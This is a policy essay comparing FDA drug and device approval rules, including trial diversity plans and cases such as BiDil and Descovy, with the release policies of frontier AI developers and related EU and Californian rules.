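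A plan consists of the company's enrolment goals, its reasons for them, and how it intends to meet them. The company must submit the plan no later than the trial's protocol, the document that describes how it will run the study. It can modify the plan afterwards. The FDA may waive the requirement because of how common the disease is and whom it affects, because following a plan would be impracticable, or to protect the public in a health emergency. The agency has 60 days to answer a waiver request, according to FDA Law Blog's *Under FDORA, FDA to Require Most Drug and Device Trials to Submit* (2023).

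Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trial Diversity Continues to Face Challenges* described the new law as a "stick" after years in which the FDA had only encouraged companies. That description fits the paperwork, but whether it also fits enrolment depends on what happens to a company that files a good plan and then misses its goals.

### What happens when a company misses its goals

Suppose a company plans a trial of 1,000 people with a goal of 130 Black participants. It enrols 45, and the trial shows a clear benefit overall with few side effects. The diversity plan provision has no penalty for the shortfall and does not change the list of reasons for refusing a drug, which does not include a missed enrolment goal. The FDA must approve a drug unless one of those reasons applies, so the shortfall cannot by itself justify a refusal.

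The 2022 law therefore requires the company to plan whom it will enrol, but not to enrol them, let alone to show that the drug works equally well for them.

The FDA can still refuse a drug if the missing participants leave it with too little information to judge safety or effectiveness in the patients on the label. According to AgencyIQ's *How FDA is already requiring companies to study the safety and effectiveness*, the agency turned down one drug, whose trial data came from China, because the participants did not reflect American patients. It has also approved drugs and then required further studies in more diverse populations. In these cases the company's problem is weak evidence about the people who will take the drug. A company with a narrow trial would not have this problem if it could prove in some other way that its drug works the same in everyone.

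*The Food and Drug Amendments of 2022* (2022), by House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats, explains that a House bill from May 2022 would have made the FDA evaluate whether it needed new powers to collect data after approval when companies missed their goals. The bill's drafters would have had little reason to include this if the plans already carried a penalty. Two years later, the law firm Reed Smith was still advising clients that it was unclear how the FDA would enforce the requirement against a company that missed its goals.

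The rules so far differ mainly in how much they demand beyond good intentions:

| Rule | Whom it covers | What it calls for | Minimum enrolment |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Revitalization Act, 1993 | Research that NIH conducts or funds | Inclusion, and a valid analysis by group | None |
| COVID-19 vaccine guidance, 2020 | Vaccine manufacturers | Diverse enrolment, as a recommendation | None |
| Section 3601, 2022 | Companies running pivotal trials | A plan with goals, once the duty takes effect | Whatever goal the company sets, with no penalty for missing it |

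### The guidance that the FDA never finished

The duty to submit plans has not taken effect. It applies only to trials that start enrolling more than 180 days after the FDA publishes final guidance, which Congress required the agency to write. Congress gave the FDA a year to produce a draft, and then nine months from the end of the public comment period to finish it (Ropes & Gray, *Congress Enacts Legislation Requiring Guidance on Clinical Research Diversity and Modernization*, 2023).

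The FDA missed the first deadline, at the end of 2023, according to RAPS's *FDA misses congressional deadline to update clinical trial diversity guidance*. It published the draft in June 2024. The FDA (2024) wrote that the plans were meant to enrol more people from historically underrepresented groups and so strengthen the evidence for the patients who would use the product. Companies would set separate enrolment goals by age group, sex, race and ethnicity, guided by how common the disease was in each group.

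Pink Sheet's *Diversity Enrichment* reported that companies running trials in several countries would still set their goals from American population data, so a firm with half its sites abroad might have to over-recruit some groups at its American sites. The FDA also told the publication that it would not carry out statistical tests on the subgroups. A company could therefore meet every goal in its plan and still have too few people in a group to show whether the drug worked as well for them.

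In January 2025 the new Trump administration issued executive orders against diversity programmes, and the FDA took the draft off its website. AJMC's *FDA Quietly Removes Draft Guidance on Diversity in Clinical Trials* reported that the agency made no formal announcement, which lawyers at Crowell & Moring considered highly unusual. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., then the nominee for health secretary, told a Senate hearing that he would finalise the guidance, according to AgencyIQ's *Status check*. The deadline of June 26, 2025 passed without a final version.

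The FDA's draft *Diversity Action Plans to Improve Enrollment of Participants from Underrepresented Populations* (2024) is back online because a court ordered the health department to restore its web pages. Its page now carries a notice that the administration rejects "gender ideology" and that the page "does not reflect reality". In August 2026 the FDA still listed the document as a draft, not for implementation.

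In December 2025 the FDA did finalise a related document, *Enhancing Participation in Clinical Trials* (2025). It recommends ways to recruit a more representative group of participants, covering sex, race, ethnicity, age, where people live, disabilities, organ problems, other illnesses and extremes of weight. An earlier version was titled *Enhancing the Diversity of Clinical Trial Populations*. The new one does not explicitly mention diversity, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Issues New Guidance for Enhancing Participation in Drug Clinical Trials* (2025). The document is separate from the guidance that Congress required, has a different FDA docket, and did not start the 180-day clock.

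The annotated text in the U.S. Code's *New drugs* shows that Congress left the diversity plan provision in place when it amended the drug statute in November 2025. Congress has not forced the FDA to act, however. AgencyIQ's *FDA pulls diversity action plan guidance, other diversity programs after executive order* had already explained that the FDA's authority to require the plans does not take effect without final guidance. An administration that dislikes the law can therefore keep the requirement from taking effect by not finalizing the guidance.

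### Whether enrolment has changed

No company has yet had to file a plan under the 2022 law, so enrolment figures cannot show whether mandatory plans work. Companies may have changed their recruitment in anticipation. An adviser at IQVIA, a large firm that runs trials for drug companies, said as much in Bloomberg Law's *Diversity in Clinical Trials at FDA Gets a Boost From New Law*, describing more "focus and intentionality" in work with trial sites. This is only evidence of effort, and IQVIA sells the service being described.

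Black Americans' share of trial participants was low to start with. Bloomberg Law cites a 2020 study that put the median at about 4.5 percent, compared with about 13 percent of the population. Population share is only a rough benchmark, because 13 percent would be too low a goal for a disease that is twice as common in Black people and too high for one that is rare among them. A fair measure of progress would compare each trial's participants with the patients who have the disease, and would cover trials that began before and after the duty took effect. The later trials needed for that comparison do not exist yet.

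### The case for the requirements

The main argument for these rules is that testing a drug in the groups it will be sold to is the most direct way to find out whether it is safe and effective for them. For decades, companies tested drugs mostly on white men, so doctors had to guess how the drugs would work in everyone else. Anna Eshoo, the member of Congress who sponsored the bill behind the diversity plans, called it both good policy and good science. On this view, inclusion helps to establish the safety and efficacy that drug law already requires, and nobody has to decide how much of either to give up for it.

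The scientific case for enrolling participants from different groups is strongest when the groups respond differently to the drug and the trial is large enough to detect the difference. When neither is true, adding participants from a small group reveals little about that group. The remaining reasons for adding them are fairness and public trust. These reasons are reasonable, but claims about better science don't support them.

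### Objections and replies

Recruiting to meet an enrollment goal can delay a trial. If Black volunteers make up 4.5 percent of those who come forward, a company would need nearly 2,900 volunteers to find 130. For a trial of 1,000 people, it would have to turn away about 1,900 others or open sites elsewhere. If the drug saves 1,000 lives a year, a six-month delay means about 500 more deaths, including some in the group that the goal was meant to help. But the law lets a company set and revise its own goals, and the FDA can waive the plan altogether. The FDA can also approve the drug and collect the missing data later, but then the under-studied patients take the drug before anyone knows how well it works for them.

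New sites and outreach also cost money, which matters most to small companies. Congress refused to accept cost as an excuse from NIH in 1993, but in 2022 it allowed waivers where a plan would be impracticable. Widening eligibility criteria is a cheaper way to include more people, because it doesn't require new sites. The FDA lists narrow criteria among the things that limit diversity, along with the burden on participants and established ways of recruiting. In July 2026 it issued three final guidance documents on widening criteria in cancer trials, covering patients' general fitness, laboratory results and the waiting time after earlier treatment. The FDA argues, as quoted by Applied Clinical Trials (2026), that unnecessarily strict criteria can slow recruitment and make the results less representative. Wider criteria can therefore sometimes make a trial faster, although admitting patients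 with weaker kidneys, for example, does not guarantee a more racially diverse group of participants.

The legal objection is that the government should not press companies to recruit people by race. Defenders can answer that the companies choose the goals, that the law reserves no places, and that Congress itself required the goals to cover race and ethnicity. Crowell & Moring's *After Trump Executive Orders, FDA Removes Diversity Guidance From Website* describes that requirement and the orders that led the FDA to remove its draft guidance. An executive order cannot repeal a statute. This defence would be harder if the FDA began refusing drugs over missed racial goals, since a goal with a penalty works much like a quota. The lack of such a penalty makes the law weak as a floor rule but easier to defend.

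Race is also a poor proxy for the biology that determines how a drug acts. Kidney function, body weight, other medicines and gene variants can change a person's response, and they vary widely within every racial group. The FDA's draft on pulse oximeters addresses the same problem by having researchers measure skin colour directly. The December 2025 guidance moves partly in this direction by covering organ problems and other illnesses.

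But researchers can measure the right trait directly only if they know what it is. Before a trial they often don't, and a difference between racial groups may be the first sign that something is wrong. Race also tracks differences in living conditions and medical care, which can affect how well a treatment works even when biology does not. It makes sense to use a direct measure where there is one and keep race as a fallback. A company would then write a different plan for each drug, and a regulator would find it hard to set one enrolment number for all of them.

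## The written rules for frontier AI models

Unlike a drug company, the developer of a frontier AI model mostly decides for itself whether to release the model, following a safety policy that it wrote and can change. Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, such policies later became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

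The policies are almost entirely about safety, and mostly about catastrophes such as an attack with a biological weapon. They cover whether a model is useful, and to whom, only indirectly.

### From a threat to a decision

The three companies' policies work roughly the same way. The developer starts with a threat model, which describes how someone could use an AI model to cause a disaster, or how the model could cause one by itself. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which that threat becomes serious, and runs evaluations to check whether the model has reached it. A model that reaches the threshold needs particular safeguards, and senior executives decide whether those safeguards are good enough to go ahead.

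Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published with the models, shows these steps in practice. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, so the model had reached the threshold for that threat. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. The company released Fable 5.1 to the public with safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly.

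The safeguards also block some harmless cybersecurity work, which makes the public version less useful. Under them, a researcher at a vetted institution can get help that an equally honest researcher elsewhere cannot, and Anthropic's policy has no test of whether the vetting is fair.

### Anthropic's promise of acceptable risk

Anthropic promised in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. The required safeguards depended on which capability thresholds the model reached. A model that could significantly help people with basic training make weapons had to resist persistent attempts at misuse, and Anthropic had to protect it from theft by most attackers other than states. A model that could dramatically speed up AI research needed protection from theft by states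 as well.

Uncertainty counted against release, because Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. If the required safeguards were not ready, the company could use quicker measures that gave the same assurance. If it could not do that, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and it would pause training of equally capable models until its security was good enough.

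This was a floor rule for safety, because no amount of benefit could make up for a missing safeguard. Anthropic considered benefits earlier, when it set the floor. It wrote that it had "weighed the risks and benefits of frontier model development" in developing the standards, but the policy doesn't show how. The policy also gives no number for acceptable risk, so a reader can't tell whether the safeguards were meant to keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below one in a thousand or one in a million.

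Benefit also appears in a footnote about temporary safeguards. If several options met the safety criteria, Anthropic would choose the one that changed customers' experience least. This priority rule is workable because more than one option can fully meet the criteria, and Anthropic can then choose between them by usefulness.

### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026 and has revised the new one several times. The latest version, 3.4, took effect on July 8. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research, which could leave the world less safe.

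The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The difference is largest for AI that automates research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that even teams backed by top-tier states could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical development work, test its models' alignment, and publish the results. It says it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

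Anthropic still makes some firmer commitments. It will keep its safeguards against help with known weapons at least as strong as they are now. If it clearly leads the field with a model that crosses the research threshold, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will also delay if necessary to match their overall risk reduction. It has made no equivalent commitment to delay when a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind, which is when the pressure to release would probably be greatest.

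The other large change is the risk-benefit determination. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, in which it must explain "whether, and if so why" it believes that benefits justify the risks. This is closer to the FDA's approach than the old policy was, but it requires much less evidence of benefit than the FDA does. The report must document threat models, evaluations and safeguards, and estimate the remaining risk, but none of the required factual headings is about benefit. An FDA reviewer also considers a particular use in particular patients, whereas Anthropic can appeal to benefits to the world in general.

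The timing is also looser. Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every model. When it releases a significantly more capable model, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but it need not add a new statement about benefits. The public may therefore get the risk-benefit explanation months after the release.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, on eight main claims. One is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Readers can challenge any of these claims, which is an advantage over a single score. Outside reviewers can do so in public but have no veto. METR, an independent evaluation group, found in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that part of Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support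 its conclusion.

Critics objected to the rewrite itself. Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. The person who led the rewrite replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted, however, that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

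A footnote in version 2.2 supports part of that reply. Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. That gave readers fair warning of an exception, but in 2026 Anthropic adopted a new general rule in advance, while writing that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

The research threshold has also been hard to define. Anthropic counts it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI research has probably doubled the pace of progress. If a normal year brings a ninefold improvement, a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). The company clarified in July that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if AI tools alone kept it from slowing further.

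Anthropic determined in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, according to its stock market filing, as reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The closest threshold in version 2.2 would have required protection against theft by states. Version 3.4 instead recommends that protection for the industry. Version 3.4 also requires an outside review if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission, asks for one.

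A company can still be careful under a weaker rule. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it could still pause development whenever it thought this appropriate. In late November, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

### Arguments from marginal risk

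Anthropic can now defend a release partly by arguing that its model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. Suppose the yearly chance of a successful biological attack is 1 percent, and the first poorly protected model raises it to 3 percent. A second, equally capable model might raise it only to 3.2 percent, because most would-be attackers can already use the first. If three more developers release similar models and each adds 0.2 percentage points, the chance reaches 3.8 percent. If any one of the five developers then withdrew its model, the chance would fall by only about 0.2 points, although the five models together added 2.8.

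The argument is correct about what one company can achieve alone, but all five companies can use it to justify continuing. Clearing a medical device by comparing it with an older product has a similar weakness, because this can preserve the older product's flaws. The FDA can at least change the standard for every manufacturer at once, which no AI developer can do.

Anthropic attaches conditions to the argument. If Anthropic finds that the industry's overall risk is high and bases its decision partly on marginal risk, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to press for regulation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, normally approve Risk Reports. When marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, the Board and the Long-Term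 Benefit Trust must approve the report too.

The Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of interpreting the policy, including what counts as a major role. The extra check could therefore depend on a decision by one of the two executives it is meant to check. However, the Board and the Trust receive every Risk Report promptly after approval and could challenge the decision then.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar clause. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind presents some safeguards in its Frontier Safety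 Framework as recommendations to the industry, because they do little good unless all the relevant developers adopt them.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model has "High" capability if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and "Critical" capability if it could create new ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with High capability needs safeguards before deployment, and one with Critical capability needs them during development too.

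Under OpenAI's framework, an internal safety group advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leadership decides whether to accept the residual risk. The test is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework aims to make the useful capabilities of frontier models available safely, but OpenAI does not have to show that a particular model's benefits justify its risk. The test also does not include how benefits or harms are distributed.

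OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. It also uses risk tiers and a test of residual risk, but sets its harm level at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. This level covers much smaller disasters, though it still counts deaths without considering who dies.

Google DeepMind's framework, now at version 3.1, sets "Critical Capability Levels" for threats including weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. When a model reaches one, the company's staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are adequate, and a governance body must accept it before deployment. Introducing the framework in 2024, the company wrote that its safeguards should take into account the overall balance of benefits and risks. Benefit can therefore affect how strict the safeguards are, but the company did not say how much benefit offsets a given risk. The framework has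 no separate test for how benefits and risks are distributed.

### European and Californian duties

Developers can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, a signatory must define measurable risk tiers, explain how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and allow a safety margin. It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable, and must otherwise hold back, restrict or withdraw the model. The link to the AI Act gives this requirement some legal force. However, the developer still chooses and justifies the level of risk it will accept, and does not have to prove any benefit.

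The Code comes closest of these rules to including justice. Signatories must assess four risks: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other large-scale risks, and the Code mentions risks to fundamental rights and non-discrimination as ones to consider. A developer could decide that unequal treatment by its model is such a risk and set a limit for it, or decide that the problem is not large enough to count.

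California's SB 53, passed in 2025, is mainly a transparency law. Large developers must publish and follow their own framework that explains, among other things, how they set thresholds and review safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. The state does not set an acceptable level of risk, so a developer could satisfy this part of the law by publishing a lenient framework and following it. A separate provision addresses access by planning a public computing cluster, but it does not affect whether a developer may release a model.

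The law defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. If these two limits were meant to be equally bad, each casualty would count for about $20 million. OpenAI's older definition of severe harm was thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which would put the figure nearer $100 million. Lawmakers and companies may not have intended this comparison, but the disasters their definitions cover depend on these limits.

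A limit in dollars also treats rich and poor victims differently, so it can contain a judgement about justice even if it looks neutral. An attack that destroys 2,000 homes worth $500,000 each does $1 billion of damage. If the homes are worth $10,000 each, an attack has to destroy 100,000 of them to do the same damage.

| Policy or law | Test for going ahead | Where benefit enters | Where distribution enters |
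|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Required safeguards keep risk acceptable | When setting the safeguards, and in choosing between adequate temporary ones | Nowhere |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Executives approve the risk assessment and plans | In the published risk-benefit determination | Only through concern about the balance of power |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Safeguards sufficiently minimise severe harm | In the stated purpose | Nowhere |
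| Google DeepMind | Governance body accepts the safety case | When choosing safeguards | No separate test |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer finds the risks acceptable | No proof of benefit required | In the search for further risks |
| California's SB 53 | Developer follows its published framework | No proof of benefit required | Not in the release decision |

### The narrow scope and who bears the risk

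Anthropic says its policy concentrates on catastrophes to stay focused on the most important measures against the worst risks, and because it deals with other concerns elsewhere, through its rules for users and its research on AI's effects on society. These are fairly good reasons for not testing a model for bias under the same policy. People who know how to stop a biological attack seldom know how to measure unequal performance between dialects, and a single document covering everything could serve both purposes badly.

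The other policies, however, set no justice requirement that a model must meet before release. Rules for users can forbid hateful or fraudulent uses, but they can't show whether a model gives worse medical advice in one language than in another. Anthropic reports tests for bias in its system cards, but its scaling policy sets no bias threshold for release.

Catastrophic risk also raises a question of justice largely separate from bias, because the people who would suffer most from a disaster may not be those who profit from the model. Suppose a release is worth $100 billion to the world, of which the developer keeps $20 billion, but carries a 1 in 100 chance of a pandemic that costs $20 trillion. The expected loss is $200 billion, so the release is bad for the world. But a developer worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $10 billion and it would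 still expect a net gain.

If the chance of the pandemic were 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would fall to $20 billion, and the release would look good for the world as a whole. But someone who cannot afford the model and lives far from a hospital may still get only extra risk from it. A public regulator that compared only total benefits and losses could correct the developer's incentives and still overlook this person.

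Developers could rightly reply that a pandemic would hurt them too, and that preventing one protects people without good hospitals most of all. That is a strong argument for spending heavily on safeguards, but it doesn't settle how much residual risk other people should have to accept. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must say whether the benefits justify the risks, but it doesn't have to ask whether the people at risk receive any of the benefits. The argument for focus is weak here, because how bad a catastrophe is depends partly on who would suffer from it.

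Anthropic does consider the distribution of power. Its research threshold partly concerns sudden changes in the global balance of power, and the company recommends that developers prevent even their own chief executives from evading the rules on using models that reach that threshold. This protects the public from a few people gaining too much power, but does not address who gets the ordinary benefits and risks of a release.

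### Proposals for a public gate

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed stating explicitly how much risk is acceptable. A risk threshold limits the probability of a given amount of harm, whereas a capability threshold describes what a model can do. They recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, but base decisions mainly on the latter because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. They considered regulators the most legitimate bodies to ultimately set risk thresholds.

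Because risk estimates are unreliable, a regulator's choice of which estimate to trust can matter more than the exact limit. Suppose a regulator allows a model to add at most a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills a thousand people, and experts' estimates range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The model passes on the lowest estimate and fails on the highest, and it would do the same if the limit were 1 in 5,000. Benefits could help justify a higher or lower limit, but a single limit on total risk would not show who bears that risk.

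Other proposals would move the decision to a government agency like the FDA. Carpenter and Ezell (*An FDA for AI?*, 2024) examined approval regulation, in which a company must run certain experiments and needs a licence that depends at least partly on the results. They found several reasons why simply copying the drug system would suit frontier AI poorly. The product is hard to define because developers keep changing it and other companies build on it. The possible harms are deeply uncertain and can spread to people who never use the model.

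The AI Now Institute (2024), a research organisation, viewed the comparison more favourably in *Lessons from the FDA for AI*. It saw value in letting a regulator keep a product off the market until the company produces evidence, and in examining efficacy as well as safety. An agency would then have to weigh demonstrated benefits against harms instead of accepting a developer's general claims about progress.

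Efficacy is the hardest part of drug approval to copy for AI. The FDA can test whether a pill lowers blood pressure in the patients on its label. A general-purpose model might write good software, translate poorly into Hausa and give legal advice of mixed quality, and it has no label specifying which of these is its purpose. A regulator could test a few common uses, but choosing them would also mean choosing whose benefits count. Requiring separate approval for each important use would be easier to justify, though it would not address a model that is dangerous however customers use it.

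In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and called for regulation like that of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Under his proposal, regulators would block or reverse the release of a model that failed high safety standards. An aviation regulator judges whether an aeroplane is safe to fly without judging whether the passengers' journeys are worthwhile, so it does not have to measure efficacy. But the safety standard must already reflect how much risk the benefits of flying are worth, and the same would be true for AI.

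In November, Amodei outlined possible legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI's risks depend on how people build it and that the right choices can make those risks very small. His five principles are risk assessments by companies, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the whole industry. Under the legislation, the government could block a model that posed an "unacceptable risk to the public", according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). The mandatory tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other national security risks, but not efficacy or fairness between groups.

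In his outline, Amodei opposes a complete pause partly because of AI's great benefits and partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build it first. But he describes the power to block a model only in terms of risk, and an official using that power would need to know whether the model's benefits can make a risk acceptable.

Amodei wants a well-defined process for these decisions so that officials do not make arbitrary or secret judgements. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks contested judgements are unavoidable because people know so little about how to measure the risks. He still supports the power to block models, because he thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work in the public's interest. A public process can require officials to give reasons and let people outside the company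 challenge those reasons, though it cannot ensure that officials weigh the risks and benefits correctly.

Amodei's outline addresses justice mainly after harm has occurred. He would keep existing liability law, so a company that failed to take reasonable care would have to pay for the resulting harm even if it had followed the new rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but says it is not enough on its own because the incentives are misaligned. Compensation is useful for harms that a company can afford and a court can trace, but it would do much less after a disaster that cost more than the company was worth.

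One of Amodei's proposals would make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Officials would not have to score each model's risks and benefits. Lifland reports that, in his group's modelling, the rule would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about 2 months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. He would like a longer wait. Such estimates help to show what each extra month of waiting would achieve, but legislators would still have to decide how much delay to AI's benefits is worth accepting for more time to make it safe.

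## Decisions in which the criteria pointed different ways

When a product does well on one criterion and badly on another, the written rules leave the decision to someone's judgment. The FDA has faced such decisions several times for drugs and devices, usually with a public vote by outside advisers and published trial results. Anthropic and OpenAI faced them in 2026 and published their own explanations.

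### An obesity implant that missed its targets

The Maestro system is an implant meant to reduce hunger by sending electrical pulses to the vagus nerve, which carries signals between the brain and the stomach. Its maker, EnteroMedics, tested it in a trial called ReCharge, in which surgeons gave 162 people with obesity a working device and 77 others a sham one. After a year, people with the working device had lost an average of 24.4 percent of their excess weight, compared with 15.9 percent for people with the sham. For someone 50 kilograms overweight, that is about 12 kilograms compared with 8.

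The company missed both efficacy targets it had set in advance. The difference between the device and the sham was 8.5 percentage points, short of the target of at least 10, and 52 percent of patients with the device lost at least a fifth of their excess weight, short of the target of 55 percent. The device still clearly worked better than the sham, with a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference of 3.1 to 13.9 points. It also easily met its safety target, as 3.7 percent of patients had a serious complication related to the device or the surgery, against a limit of 15 percent.

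In June 2014 an FDA advisory panel voted 8 to 1 that the device was safe, 5 to 4 that it was not effective, and 6 to 2, with one abstention, that its benefits outweighed its risks. At least two of the six who favoured it on the last question must therefore have voted that it was not effective. Their votes may have been consistent, since someone can think a benefit is too small to call a device effective and still worth a small risk. But the law makes effectiveness a separate requirement, and the majority voted no on that question. The panel was not asked to vote on how the benefits were distributed.

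The FDA does not have to follow its panels, and it approved the device in January 2015. It limited approval to adults who had a body mass index of 35 to 45, had at least one related illness, and had already tried a weight-loss programme. The agency cited results at 18 months, the panel's last vote, and a survey of the risks that people with obesity would accept. It also required the company to follow at least 100 patients for five years.

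So the FDA approved the device even though it missed the efficacy targets the company had set before the trial. There is a decent case for the decision. About 32 percent of people with the sham device lost at least a fifth of their excess weight. With the working device, roughly 20 more people in every 100 did so, while about 4 in 100 had a serious complication. Readers can calculate this from the published results and may disagree with the FDA about whether the benefit justifies the risk. The case against the decision is that targets set in advance stop a company from presenting any result as a success, but only if the regulator enforces them even when the miss is small. The device sold poorly, and its maker later stopped marketing it, but that reflects the choices of surgeons, insurers and patients more than the balance of benefit and risk.

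### A heart drug for one racial group

BiDil combines two old generic drugs, isosorbide dinitrate and hydralazine, in one pill for heart failure. The FDA refused to approve it in 1997 because the trials behind the application did not provide convincing evidence for patients in general. When researchers reanalyzed those trials, the combination seemed to work better in Black patients. This was weak evidence, since anyone who divides a trial into enough groups will often find one that did well by chance, but it was enough to justify a new trial.

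In that trial, A-HeFT, 1,050 patients who identified as Black and had moderate or severe heart failure took either BiDil or a placebo on top of their usual medicines. The investigators stopped the trial early, in 2004, because more patients were dying on placebo. By then 10.2 percent of the placebo group had died, compared with 6.2 percent of the BiDil group. BiDil therefore prevented one death for every 25 people treated, over an average of about ten months.

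In June 2005 the FDA approved BiDil for "self-identified black patients", the first time it had approved a drug for a single racial group. Safety and efficacy both supported approval for the people in the trial. The harder question was whether the label should cover anyone else. The trial included no patients of other races, so it could not show that the drug worked only in Black patients, or better in them. A broad label would have covered people for whom the FDA had already found the evidence too weak. The narrow label used race as a stand-in for some unknown difference in biology or circumstances, and gave official support to the idea that the races need different medicines.

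The company also had a reason to prefer the narrow label. Its patent on using the combination in heart failure generally was due to expire in 2007, while a patent on using it in Black patients lasted until 2020. This helps to explain why nobody ran the more informative trial, with patients of every race, but it doesn't make the existing trial's result any less real.

Approval did little to get BiDil to the patients it was meant for, although it had looked like a gain for justice because it gave an underserved group a proven treatment. The company charged far more than the two generic drugs cost separately, sales were disappointing, and the company stopped promoting BiDil in 2008. In a 2013 study of American hospitals, Golwala and colleagues found that only about 22 percent of eligible Black patients went home with a prescription for the combination in any form.

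### An HIV drug that excluded women

Gilead tested its pill Descovy for preventing HIV in a trial called DISCOVER, which compared it with Truvada, an older Gilead pill already approved for the same purpose. About 5,400 men and transgender women who have sex with men took part. Seven people taking Descovy became infected, against 15 taking Truvada. The difference could have been chance, but the trial showed that Descovy was not meaningfully worse. Descovy was also somewhat gentler on the kidneys and bones.

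The trial of Descovy for HIV prevention included no cisgender women, although women accounted for about one in five new HIV diagnoses in the United States. Gilead still asked the FDA to approve the drug for them, citing its level in blood cells as evidence that it would work. It was uncertain whether that level predicts protection in vaginal tissue. In August 2019 the FDA's advisers voted 16 to 2 in favour of approval for men and transgender women who have sex with men, and 10 to 8 against approval for cisgender women. In October the FDA approved Descovy but excluded people at risk through receptive vaginal sex, because nobody had tested whether it worked for them.

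Refusing approval entirely would have denied the drug to people for whom the evidence was strong. Approving it for everyone would have offered women a drug that might not protect them, when they could take Truvada, which had been shown to work. The restriction was therefore a sensible choice on safety and efficacy. The unfairness began when Gilead chose whom to study, and the FDA's decision continued it. Gilead could then sell to most of its market without having tested the drug in women, so it had less reason to run that test quickly.

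The result for women came five years later, from PURPOSE 1, a trial among more than 5,000 adolescent girls and young women in South Africa and Uganda. Among those assigned to Descovy, 39 of 2,136 became infected, a rate of 2.02 per 100 person-years. That was not statistically significantly different from the estimated rate of 2.41 without any preventive drug. The rate with Truvada was 1.69.

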